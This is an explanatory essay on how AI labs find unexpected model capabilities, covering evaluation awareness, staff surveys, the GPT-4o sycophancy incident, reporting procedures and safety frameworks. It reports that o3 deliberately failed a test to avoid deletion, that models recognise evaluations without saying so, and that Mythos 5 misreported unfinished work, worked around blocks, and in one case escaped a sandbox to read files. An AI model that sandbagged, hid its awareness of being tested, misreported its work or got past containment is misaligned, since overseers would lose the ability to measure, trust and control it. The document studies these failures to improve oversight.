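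The researchers checked several simpler explanations. They compared the probabilities of the two answers, so formatting errors could not have caused the swings. Scores on ten ordinary datasets changed smoothly over the same training, so the models were not unstable in general. One more training step barely changed the answers, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Wen and colleagues think shallow and general ways of solving a problem compete for space in the model, and the latest training data determines which wins. In a small experiment, they could steer the outcome by choosing the data. Larger models had fewer problems with easy tasks but behaved the same way on harder ones.

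The tests are deliberately misleading toy problems, and the smooth scores on ordinary datasets suggest that most abilities don't vanish like this. The study provides no evidence about dangerous skills, but it undermines the idea that an ability, once learned, must show up in every later checkpoint. Steady scores on the measures a lab tracks also don't rule out large swings in something it doesn't measure.

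Post-training can have a similar effect. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, saved eight checkpoints while training small models with up to 7 billion weights. Depending on the model and test, for 6.4% to 56.1% of questions, at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final model did not. The highest figures may partly reflect lucky guesses. They come from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, where a model that guessed independently at each of eight checkpoints would get about 90% of questions right at least once. On the two mathematics tests in the main results, where guessing correctly is much harder, the range was 6.4% to 29.8%, so a lab that tested only the final model could still miss many problems that the model had solved earlier in training.

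The researchers also divided 64 attempts at each problem among all eight checkpoints. On a set of competition problems, this solved over 19 percentage points more than giving all 64 attempts to the final model. Someone checking a colleague's surprising result should therefore use the same saved checkpoint. A result that doesn't reproduce on a newer one may still have been real, and the ability may come back.

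### When the model recognises a test

A formal evaluation avoids many of the problems of a casual session because it has a fixed number of attempts, suitable tools, and people or software that can judge the answers. But it covers only the abilities someone thought to test, and it usually looks like a test. Informal probing covers more ground, as OpenAI's hackathons did, but its results are hard to interpret without a count of the attempts. The model may also be less likely to notice that someone is testing it, which would be another advantage of informal probing.

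Models are good at telling tests from real use when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Among the commercial models, the newest in each family did best. Questions that worked well on one model could be close to useless on another.

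OpenAI found an even larger contrast in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which had GPT-5.2 classify its own conversations as tests or real use. The model labelled 98.9% to 100% of the records in each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. It mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called solution.py. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from users informally testing what the model could do, or from students asking for help with assignments.

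Those mistakes weaken the case for casual probing. An employee who types a riddle or a favourite trick question gives the model something that looks like a test. It is mainly people using the model for their own work who avoid this problem. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites supporting measurements, in which internal signs of recognising a test appeared in about 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming test, and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

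Training can give a model the habit of thinking about tests, even before any safety work. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, follows o3 through part of the reinforcement learning meant to improve its abilities. Over that period, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was facing such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on tests of ability, although the model reasoned more about how it would be graded. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) compares two versions of an open model that differ only in that the later one had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning. The later version mentioned being tested roughly twice as often. An early checkpoint may therefore behave more naturally in a test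 than a release candidate, even if it is less capable.

A model may recognise a test without writing that it does. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor disclosed it in 11%. Reading the model's reasoning is so a poor way to find out how often it recognises a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

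Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the model behaves, and the evidence that it does is mixed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites two studies of this. In one, on open reasoning models, saying "this is a test" had little effect on what the model did. In the other, it made the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found only weak links between detecting a test and changing behaviour, though it studied the behaviour change in depth in only one model.

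Most of this work is about whether models behave well, and much less is about whether they hide what they can do. Deliberately doing badly on a test is called sandbagging. The clearest example is o3, which took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. As O'Brien describes it, the model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately failed the test. The researchers had designed the situation to encourage sandbagging, and o3 usually didn't do it. In one set of such tests, o3 underperformed on purpose in 1.7% of samples from a late training checkpoint and in 10.8% from the released model. Sandbagging is therefore worth taking seriously, but these rates are too low to assume that it explains a low score on an ordinary test.

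Ordinary use can also find things that tests miss even when the model does not recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic's explanations for what its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview missed, such as the rarity of the behaviour, would hold even if the model had not recognised the review.

### Making tests more like ordinary use

Evaluators have responded by making tests more like real use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) presents DISH, a method that runs the model inside the software that real users have, rather than an imitation of it. It also describes LURE, which replays a record of real work and adds the test question at the end.

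OpenAI's method is to take real conversations with an older model, remove the last answer and have the new model write its own. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognising a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. The method would have caught a new habit in GPT-5.1 before release, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. But for GPT-5.4, the predicted rate of this habit was 1.7 in 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2.

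They also tried this with roughly 120,000 of their colleagues' Codex sessions, which is close to replaying internal use. Since an untested model should not act on live systems, another model simulated the tools' responses. When the simulating model had access to the original session and code, a third model trying to pick out the real record chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, so it could hardly tell them apart.

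Replaying old conversations has two serious gaps as a way to detect dangerous abilities. First, if something happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has less than a 10% chance of including it. Second, old conversations contain what people asked an older model to do. Nobody asks for a working exploit overnight from a model they know can't produce one, so replaying their requests may never test the new ability. An employee who wonders what the new checkpoint can do is more likely to ask for one.

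### Making informal testing systematic

Some researchers have tried to automate this kind of open-ended testing. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) had one model invent tasks for another, or for itself. The first model reads some earlier tasks, proposes a new kind and writes the code to run and score it. The system discards ideas that are too similar to old ones, gives each remaining task to the model under test several times, and classifies the results as abilities or failures. The process is open-ended, like a hackathon, but the system records every attempt.

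When GPT-4o both proposed tasks and attempted them, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about 10 cents each. The tasks included code, legal questions and puzzles. GPT-4o solved a riddle with 17 clues but failed at three simple arithmetic operations in a row. About 20% of its proposals were still new at the end, so the search was far from complete.

Human reviewers judged 92.2% of a sample of the tasks clear and valid, and they mostly agreed with the automatic scoring. However, the scoring was slightly too generous, and it agreed least with the reviewers on very difficult tasks, where a surprising new ability would matter most. A current model would probably invent harder tasks and judge them better than GPT-4o, which is now very old. Without a laboratory, it still couldn't confirm that a biological protocol works. This kind of search is much more trustworthy when a computer can check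 the result, as with a software exploit.

Research on vibe-testing has instead tried to copy what individual users do. Besides their survey, Itzhak and colleagues collected 40 public comparisons of models from blogs, forums and videos. They concluded that people's own needs shape what they ask, including how hard or vague the task is, and how they judge the answer. In the survey, 92% of respondents judged answers by correctness, 59% by clarity and 41% by how well the answer suited their work.

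The researchers found that rewriting coding problems for a particular kind of user could change which model won. In a comparison of GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o for a beginner at programming, one model's share of wins rose from 9% on the original problems to 94% on the rewritten ones. With a neutral rewording, it was 8%, so the change came from adapting the problems to the user.

These are preferences about programming help, and most came from other models, so they don't measure ability. The approach could still help with safety testing. Specialists write most dangerous-capability tests and phrase the requests as specialists would. A lab could instead describe a user with no training in security or biology, generate the requests such a person might make, and score the answers by whether they work. The lab could then test, with a known number of attempts, whether an untrained person can get a dangerous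 result just by asking, which is the question Anthropic's overnight exploits raised.

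## Recording a staff finding and passing it on

Even a well-logged finding is useless if it never reaches someone who will act on it. Anthropic's system cards show several ways employees' impressions of a model end up in an official safety assessment. Most of these ways involve collecting opinions about how well the model works, so they could easily miss a surprising dangerous ability.

### From casual remarks to system cards

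In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic summarises "casual reports" from people who used the model in their work. Staff complained that it pressed on when it should have stopped, wrote so densely that even experts struggled, needlessly refused some research tasks, and answered requests nobody had made. Some praised it for catching wrong conclusions from other AI agents it was directing. Anthropic calls these reports "frequent" or "scattered" but doesn't say how many people made them.

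Anthropic asks readers to treat the card's "Impressions" section as illustrative, and not to weigh it for or against the formal evaluations. That is sensible for remarks about the model's sense of humour, but some of the section is relevant to safety testing. Early testers could give the model a task and leave it for many hours, while people who worked with it interactively found the benefits less clear, and some thought it too slow. An employee who typed a few prompts and watched the replies could therefore have badly underrated it.

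For part of this section, Anthropic gave the model access to internal Slack discussions about itself and asked it to describe its own habits. Separate copies gave consistent answers, though Anthropic warns that the model tends to tell overly neat stories. This is an easy way to gather remarks that nobody has filed, but it lets the model being assessed select the evidence about itself.

Staff's informal knowledge also affects the formal tests. Anthropic's longest biology studies, which needed human participants, used an earlier snapshot of the model. The company chose that snapshot partly based on "internal knowledge of the differences between snapshots". It also interviewed researchers about whether AI assistance explained the model's unusually large jump in ability. The researchers attributed the jump to human research, but Anthropic considered the details too sensitive to publish.

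The Responsible Scaling Officer also relied on impressions to make the final judgement on whether Mythos Preview could replace Anthropic's researchers. After talking to employees and observing how research was going, the officer decided that the model was not close to doing so. Anthropic admits that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement.

### Surveys of staff

Anthropic also surveys its staff. Its safety framework has a threshold for automated research, which a model reaches if it could replace all of the company's research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Most of the company's automated tests for this threshold were no longer informative, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for Claude Opus 4.6. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within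 three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found serious faults in this survey. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so respondents who put the chance at 1% had to give the same answer as those who put it at 45%. Respondents could see from the title and opening lines that their answers would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table containing the main question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which could have nudged people towards a reassuring answer.

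Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic messaged those five directly to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure. Still, a company that questions only the people who gave worrying answers is likely to end up with fewer such answers.

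METR also doubts that employees can judge such things accurately, because of its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity. In a 2025 experiment, experienced programmers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools were much weaker then, but the programmers misjudged their own work, which they knew well. METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of this kind, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a risky field of research.

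For Mythos Preview, Anthropic surveyed 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its supporting software. This time, the company did not follow up with the respondents, although it suspected the numbers would fall if it did.

A sample of 18 is too small to show what the whole staff thinks. Even if Anthropic had picked the 18 at random, one positive answer would be compatible with up to about 27% of staff agreeing. An average is also the wrong measure for detecting an ability, because the one person who said yes may have found a way of using the model that the other 17 had not tried. That person may also have been careless, and Anthropic could find out by asking for a demonstration.

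METR recommends using larger samples, wording questions neutrally, and either adding an answer option for chances below 1% or letting respondents enter any percentage. It also wants Anthropic to state what access respondents had to the model and for how long. Someone who has used a new model for two days can't know much about its limits.

Anthropic has also asked staff how much faster they work with a model than without AI. For Mythos Preview, the answers varied widely, with a geometric mean of about four times. A geometric mean gives less weight to a few very high answers than an ordinary average does. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 included an earlier survey of internal use, in which heavy users reported a median of about two times and a mean above three. The two surveys used different averages and possibly different kinds of respondents, so they don't show that the speed-up doubled.

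Anthropic argues that a fourfold speed-up on individual tasks speeds up research by much less, because experiments also need computing power. It estimates that Mythos Preview less than doubled the overall pace of progress. Doubling that pace through faster individual work would take a speed-up roughly ten times larger than the one staff reported. This leaves a wide margin for exaggeration in the survey, but the margin depends on Anthropic's own estimate of how much extra work adds to progress.

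### What the latest cards use instead

Anthropic has since moved away from asking staff for their opinions. Its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5 includes no staff survey on whether the model could replace a researcher. Extensive daily use was still the company's main reason for concluding that it could not, but it backed this up with a sample of 886 uses of a nearly final version. Another Claude model searched the records for mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 cases, Mythos 5 had stated a guess as fact, and in 16 it had reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In nine, it had worked around a block when it should have stopped.

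These figures are much more useful than words like "frequent" or "scattered", because readers can see how many records Anthropic examined. But Anthropic was searching for shortcomings, so it would probably have missed a dangerous ability.

Anthropic still uses staff estimates of productivity, combined with data on how much of its research involves AI, but it keeps many of these measures private. The June card also includes casual reports of problems, such as the model stopping work early or imagining that a user had approved a risky action. Anthropic notes that some of this feedback does not match what it finds when it tries to measure the same problems.

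The September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no separate section for surveys or casual reports. Under "Reports from pilot use", Anthropic lists automated monitoring of internal use and an incident from outside testing, in which a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Monitoring measures how often a known problem occurs better than a survey does, but it can't replace a way to report problems that nobody had thought to monitor.

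### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, even though its testers had raised concerns. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains in detail what went wrong.

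OpenAI had built the update by testing many small changes separately and then combining them. One change rewarded the model for answers that got a thumbs-up from users, who sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. The company's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

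OpenAI then ran fixed sets of test questions and safety tests on the combined model, and let a small number of users try it. Experienced staff also spent time talking to it, which the company calls a "vibe check". The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

None of the testers explicitly identified the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy as a risk for some time and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. It released the model because the test results were good, despite a few people's unease.

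OpenAI finished the release on Friday and watched the reactions over the weekend. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the vibe checks. Interconnects AI is more sympathetic to OpenAI, which had something like hundreds of signals to consider, and notes that relying on personal judgement feels risky. Who is right depends on how often the testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, which OpenAI does not disclose. If they felt uneasy about every update, their warning was almost useless. A lab can learn how far to trust its testers by recording their doubts before each release and comparing them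 with what happens afterwards.

It is also unclear whether the testers tried exactly what users received. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, who designed models at OpenAI, as saying that the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the testers used a different system message, they may have seen a milder version of the problem.

The warning reached the people deciding on the release, but it was too vague to act on, and nobody had the job of turning it into a measurement. A better way of passing it on would not have been enough. Someone could have described a hundred bad plans to the old and new versions and counted how often each approved. That might have taken a day, and it would have given the decision-makers a number to weigh against the user trials.

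The case is only a partial guide to what happens when an employee notices a dangerous ability by chance, because it concerns the model's behaviour and OpenAI had asked these people to test the model. But a passing remark from someone with no testing role would probably be taken even less seriously.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, hallucination or personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the user trials look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. It did not say who could block a release on these grounds, or how strong the testers' doubts would have to be.

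### A procedure for handling a finding

The procedure below covers surprising results in areas where the lab's framework sets a threshold, such as biological weapons, hacking and automated AI research. It is this reference's own synthesis, not any lab's published policy. The time limits are judgements that a lab should adjust after trying them.

1. Record the attempt within an hour. The employee clicks a button, and the software saves the exact checkpoint, the prompt and output, the settings, the tools available to the model and the number of attempts, including failures. The employee adds a sentence or two about why the result is surprising.
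2. Reproduce it within a day. A second person repeats the prompt at least 20 times on the same checkpoint, tries some rewordings, and does the same with an older model for comparison.
3. Ask an expert in the field to judge the results. The expert should not know which model produced which answer, and should add new problems whose solutions the model can't have memorised.
4. Notify a named owner within four hours of the first result, even if nobody has reproduced it yet. The owner must have no responsibility for the release date and needs a deputy for nights and holidays.
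5. Decide within 24 hours of the notice. The owner can close the report, ask for more attempts, start a formal evaluation or restrict access to the checkpoint. The owner writes down the reason and sends it to the employee who made the report.

The record of a finding should include the test settings, because they can change a result without anyone noticing. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a fault that had limited some models to 200,000 tokens at a time, although they could handle a million. It later discovered that scores on one of its research tasks depended on the type of processor the test ran on. When Anthropic repeated the task on a single type, Claude Opus 4.7's average speed-up rose from about 35 times to 51 times.

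If reporting a finding means filling in a long form and attending a meeting, employees may stop trying odd prompts, or try them and not report the results. The software should therefore do nearly all of the recording. Employees should also never have to justify their curiosity, as long as they had permission to use the checkpoint and did not run anything harmful outside a sandbox.

The owner may also receive too many reports. If 2,000 employees each filed one a month and a first look took 15 minutes, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about three full-time reviewers. A large lab can afford this, and limiting reports to a few dangerous areas should greatly reduce the number. The greater danger is that reviewers get used to false alarms, as staff may have done with vague complaints about new models. Reviewers should therefore see the count of successes and failures before they read the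 employee's description.

A report that contains a working exploit or instructions for making a toxin can itself be dangerous. The notice to the owner should name the area and the checkpoint but leave out the output. The lab keeps the output in a restricted store for the expert and the person repeating the test. Posting a screenshot in a company-wide Slack channel may get a faster reaction, but it also shows the method to everyone there.

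The hardest problem is that a duty to act on findings gives a lab a reason to make fewer of them. A manager with a deadline may discourage staff from trying prompts about pathogens. Lawyers may worry that a written report would later prove that the company knew about a danger. A lab can partly counter this by setting aside a few hours for open exploration of each major checkpoint and recording how much staff do. If staff have run thousands of sessions and filed no reports, senior managers should ask why. These measures still depend on managers wanting to know what staff find, which is one reason legal protection for employees who report to outsiders also matters.

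### One invented finding, hour by hour

In this example, an engineer with no training in biology tries a checkpoint that is still in post-training. All the details are invented.

| Time since the first result | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | The engineer asks why her brother's laboratory keeps failing to grow a harmless virus. Two answers are useless. The third identifies a fault that took the laboratory three weeks to find. | She saves all three attempts and files a report. |
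| 2 hours | The owner, who leads the biological safety team, receives the notice. | Nobody may make new copies of the checkpoint. People already using it may continue. |
| 6 hours | A colleague runs the successful prompt 20 times on the same checkpoint, which finds the fault 7 times. The lab's latest released model finds it once in 20 attempts. | The owner calls in a virologist. |
| 23 hours | The virologist writes four new problems about harmless viruses and marks ten answers to each from both models. The checkpoint is right 18 times out of 40, and the released model 3 times. | She tells the owner that the improvement is real and that memorised answers are unlikely to explain it. |
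| 25 hours | The owner reviews the results. | Only 12 named people may use the checkpoint. A formal evaluation begins, and training continues. |
| 12 days | In the evaluation, people without training still fail at several practical steps, even with the model's help. | The model is below the threshold. Staff regain access, with a filter on biology, and the four problems join the automatic tests for later checkpoints. |

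The owner restricts access after about a day, before anyone knows whether the ability is dangerous. The virologist has shown only that the checkpoint is better at solving problems with harmless viruses, and a novice trying to make a weapon would face many other obstacles. But the restriction disrupts little because the checkpoint is not yet a product, and the owner can easily lift it. Letting hundreds of people use the checkpoint for another 11 days would have been harder to undo if the evaluation had found the ability dangerous.

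Training continues because a restricted checkpoint can't do much harm while it stays on the lab's servers. Some people would object that further training could strengthen the ability before the evaluation is over. A cautious owner could require a repeat of the virologist's test on each new checkpoint until then.

If the colleague had seen no successes in 20 attempts, the owner should have marked the report "not reproduced" and kept it, so that the lab could retry the prompt on later checkpoints.

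### What aviation does with near misses

Airlines have had a similar problem with warnings not reaching the right people. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance from air traffic control allowed them to fly. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed the same way on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

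In 1976, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying in the United States, set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It had NASA run it, because pilots were unlikely to confess mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send in reports, and NASA removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The FAA does not use the reports to punish people, except where they involve accidents or crimes. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

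A lab can copy several parts of this system. The person who receives a report should have no power to punish the reporter and no stake in the release. Reports should have a deadline, and employees should hear what came of them, as pilots do through NASA's safety bulletins. The volume of reports also suggests that an organisation can handle a large number if it pays people to read them.

The comparison also fails because aviation's system mainly removes the fear of punishment for a mistake. An employee who discovers that a model can write an exploit has made no mistake. She is more likely to worry about delaying her colleagues' work by two weeks, and a promise not to punish her would not address that worry.

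AI findings are also harder to share than pilots' reports. A pilot's report stays useful after NASA removes the names, but the dangerous part of an AI report is often the prompt and output, which others need to reproduce the result. Delays also matter more. A warning about an airport approach can still save lives months later because the approach may stay the same for years, whereas a lab may replace a checkpoint within days.

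Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, in aviation or in AI, because nobody knows how many people saw it and didn't report it. But an AI lab can log every session with a checkpoint and search the logs for similar results that nobody reported.

Finally, NASA is independent of the airlines, whereas the owner of a lab's findings works for the lab. A lab that found a dangerous ability could warn its own staff and leave competitors unaware that their next models might have it too, much as United warned its own pilots but not TWA's. It could instead tell other labs what kind of ability it found and how to test for it, without revealing the prompt that worked.

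## What starts formal testing under the labs' safety frameworks

Under their safety frameworks, Anthropic has to publish regular reports on risk, OpenAI has to test before certain deployments, and Google DeepMind has to test before it first releases a new model. None of the frameworks requires the company to test a model because an employee noticed something surprising. Such a finding can inform any of these processes, but only if someone in charge decides it matters.

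METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists concrete timelines for evaluations as one of the elements these policies share. The first timelines used numbers that anyone could check, but the current ones depend much more on each lab's own judgement.

### The earlier rules, based on computing power

Effective compute is the amount of calculation that goes into training a model, adjusted for better algorithms. In an example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a lab uses three times as much computing power and its algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute increases ninefold. More effective compute usually makes a model more capable, so labs planned to test each time effective compute had grown by a set factor.

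OpenAI set the factor at two in its draft framework of December 2023. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the company would fine-tune the model to bring out dangerous abilities, then test it with and without safeguards. Anthropic set the factor at four. It also required new tests after three months of post-training improvements, and extended that interval to six months in October 2024.

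Suppose a lab with a fourfold rule tests a model at 1 unit of effective compute. The next test is due at 4 units, so a checkpoint at 3.9 units is still untested. If the lab's effective compute grows tenfold a year, it goes from 1 unit to 3.9 in log 3.9 ÷ log 10 = 0.59 years, or about seven months. By then, staff could be prompting a checkpoint with nearly four times the effective compute of the last one evaluators tested.

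If a rule requires testing after a k-fold increase, and growth is g-fold per year, the longest gap between tests is 12 × log k ÷ log g months. The table shows this gap for three growth rates. The highest, 81-fold, is Anthropic's illustration of progress at twice the normal rate, assuming the normal rate is ninefold per year.

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Longest gap under a doubling rule | Longest gap under a fourfold rule |
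|---|---|---|
| 9-fold | 3.8 months | 7.6 months |
| 10-fold | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
| 81-fold | 1.9 months | 3.8 months |

Unlike a calendar rule, a compute rule brings tests closer together when progress speeds up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it increases by a factor of about 3.2 in six months. If it grows 81-fold a year, it increases by a factor of nine in six months, and a lab that tested only by the calendar would in some half-years miss two tests that a fourfold compute rule would have triggered.

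Growth is also less smooth than the formula assumes, since a single large training run could cover the whole range in weeks. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* makes a related argument against wide spacing between tests, citing research in which in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. On this argument, a dangerous capability might emerge over a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests, so OpenAI's closer spacing was wiser if the company could keep to it.

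Anthropic had planned for this problem by including a safety margin in its first policy. A model that passed its tests was meant to stay below the danger level even with six times the effective compute. If that margin had been reliable, the checkpoint at 3.9 units would have been safe without a test. But in a 2024 review, still available on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. It thought the risk was minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly.

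### Why computing power became a poor guide

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while adding little to the total computing power used to train it, because the model has already gained most of its knowledge and skills in pretraining. If the model sometimes succeeds at a task, reinforcement learning can make the successful approach more common, which takes much less computing power than teaching the skill from scratch.

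Long tasks magnify the effect of a modest gain in reliability. If a model has to get all ten steps of a task right, it finishes 11% of the time at 80% reliability per step, and 60% of the time at 95%.

The K2 Team's figures show that a rule based on compute might miss capability gains late in training. The final fine-tuning of its largest model covered 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the 17 trillion used in pretraining and mid-training. If each token takes about the same compute at every stage, this fine-tuning raised total compute by only about 2%, yet the model's pass rate on Terminal-Bench rose by about half. The fine-tuning used worked demonstrations rather than reinforcement learning, but a rule that requires testing after a fourfold increase in compute would have missed the gain with either method.

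A lab could count such a gain as an improvement in its algorithms, and so as extra effective compute, but it would first have to test the model to know how much to add. Better tools and longer reasoning are a further problem because they can add ability without any training.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets no compute interval for testing. OpenAI explained that advances in reasoning could produce new abilities with less training than before, and that this let it release better models more often. It therefore wanted automated tests that could keep up, along with occasional deeper studies. Some reinforcement learning runs are now large enough to trigger testing under a compute rule, but a lab can't assume that every important run will be.

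Anthropic's fourfold rule lasted longer. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the last version before a complete rewrite in February 2026, which replaced the interval with regular reports. The rewrite also weakened Anthropic's commitments about what it would do after a test. Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its protections kept the risk acceptably low. It now argues that if careful labs pause while others carry on, the least careful ones will set the pace, so it can't promise to follow the recommendations it makes for the whole industry.

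Compute thresholds still exist in law. OpenAI covers them in a separate document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, and its own safety tests do not depend on them.

### What the current frameworks require

The table compares the current texts, using the labs' own words where the wording decides the matter.

| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
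| What obliges the lab to test | A risk report "every 3-6 months", and extra analyses of some models | A deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" | The "first external deployment" of a new model, and some later versions |
| Who makes the determination | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders | "The appropriate governance function" |
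| Checkpoints still in training | No set point for testing | Covered if forecasts suggest a severe risk | Checks for large changes after post-training runs |
| Models in internal use | Covered if Anthropic determines that they greatly raise certain risks | "Significant agents deployed only internally", if they are a large advance | Risk review before high-risk uses, if the model has reached certain levels |
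| Can a staff observation start a test? | Not by itself | Not by itself, though it could bring an update within the rules | Not by itself, though it could help set off an alert |

Anthropic has to test its models because it has to publish reports on them. Each report must include evaluations of all of Anthropic's public models and some internal ones. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

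OpenAI's rules cover every frontier model it plans to release, as well as major changes to existing products, such as letting customers fine-tune a model. Before deployment, each model goes through automated tests with score levels OpenAI set in advance. The Safety Advisory Group can then decide whether the model has reached a threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as testing by outside experts or a laboratory study. The group also recommends safeguards, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

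Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, cover harm that is significant but not severe. Google may skip the full assessment when it gives a new model only to a small number of trusted testers. For later versions of a model, Google decides whether the model has improved enough to undermine the earlier judgement that it was safe.

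### Models in training and in internal use

OpenAI's framework is the clearest about why a lab might have to test a model before it is finished. It has two thresholds in each area of risk, High and Critical. A model that reaches High, the lower threshold, needs safeguards against misuse before release and strong security during development. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never releases it. OpenAI has to stop developing the model until it has worked out what those safeguards should be.

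A model reaches the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in either of two ways:

- With suitable tools, and without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every level of severity in many well-protected, critical systems in the real world.
- Given only a broad goal, it can devise new strategies for attacking well-protected targets and carry them out from start to finish.

One working exploit, like the one Anthropic's engineers got overnight, would fall well short of this because it would not show that the model could attack many systems or find flaws of every severity. It might support a High rating, which covers a model that automates finding and exploiting flaws useful in real attacks.

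To catch a dangerous model before release, OpenAI will select "an appropriate checkpoint during development" for testing if its forecasts and threat analysis justify it. This works for dangers the company expects, but much less well for abilities its forecasts missed.

OpenAI has since recognised that it needs more rules for training. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the framework would change to combine safeguards for training and deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that a lab should need structured safety documents before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Training would then trigger a safety review, without waiting for a planned release. The company was still writing a framework to make this standard practice. By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk*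 set out separate precautions for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Google checks its checkpoints the most regularly. When it finishes a post-training run, it typically compares the new checkpoint with the last one that had a full assessment. It considers the model's size, origin and general benchmark scores, and may run shorter versions of its tests for dangerous abilities. This would catch a large overall improvement but could miss a narrow one, such as a new skill at troubleshooting virus cultures, if the general scores hardly moved. A completely new model also has no earlier assessment of its own to compare with.

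Internal use gets less attention in all three texts. Google DeepMind reviews the remaining risk before "high-risk internal deployments", such as using a model to build the company's security systems or automate AI research. But this review applies to models that have already reached a threshold for automated research or misalignment, and the only fixed deadline for checking whether a model has reached one is its first external release. Google does not require deployment safeguards against misuse, such as for weapons or hacking, when a model is used internally. It considers background checks and restricted access enough to deal with dishonest employees.

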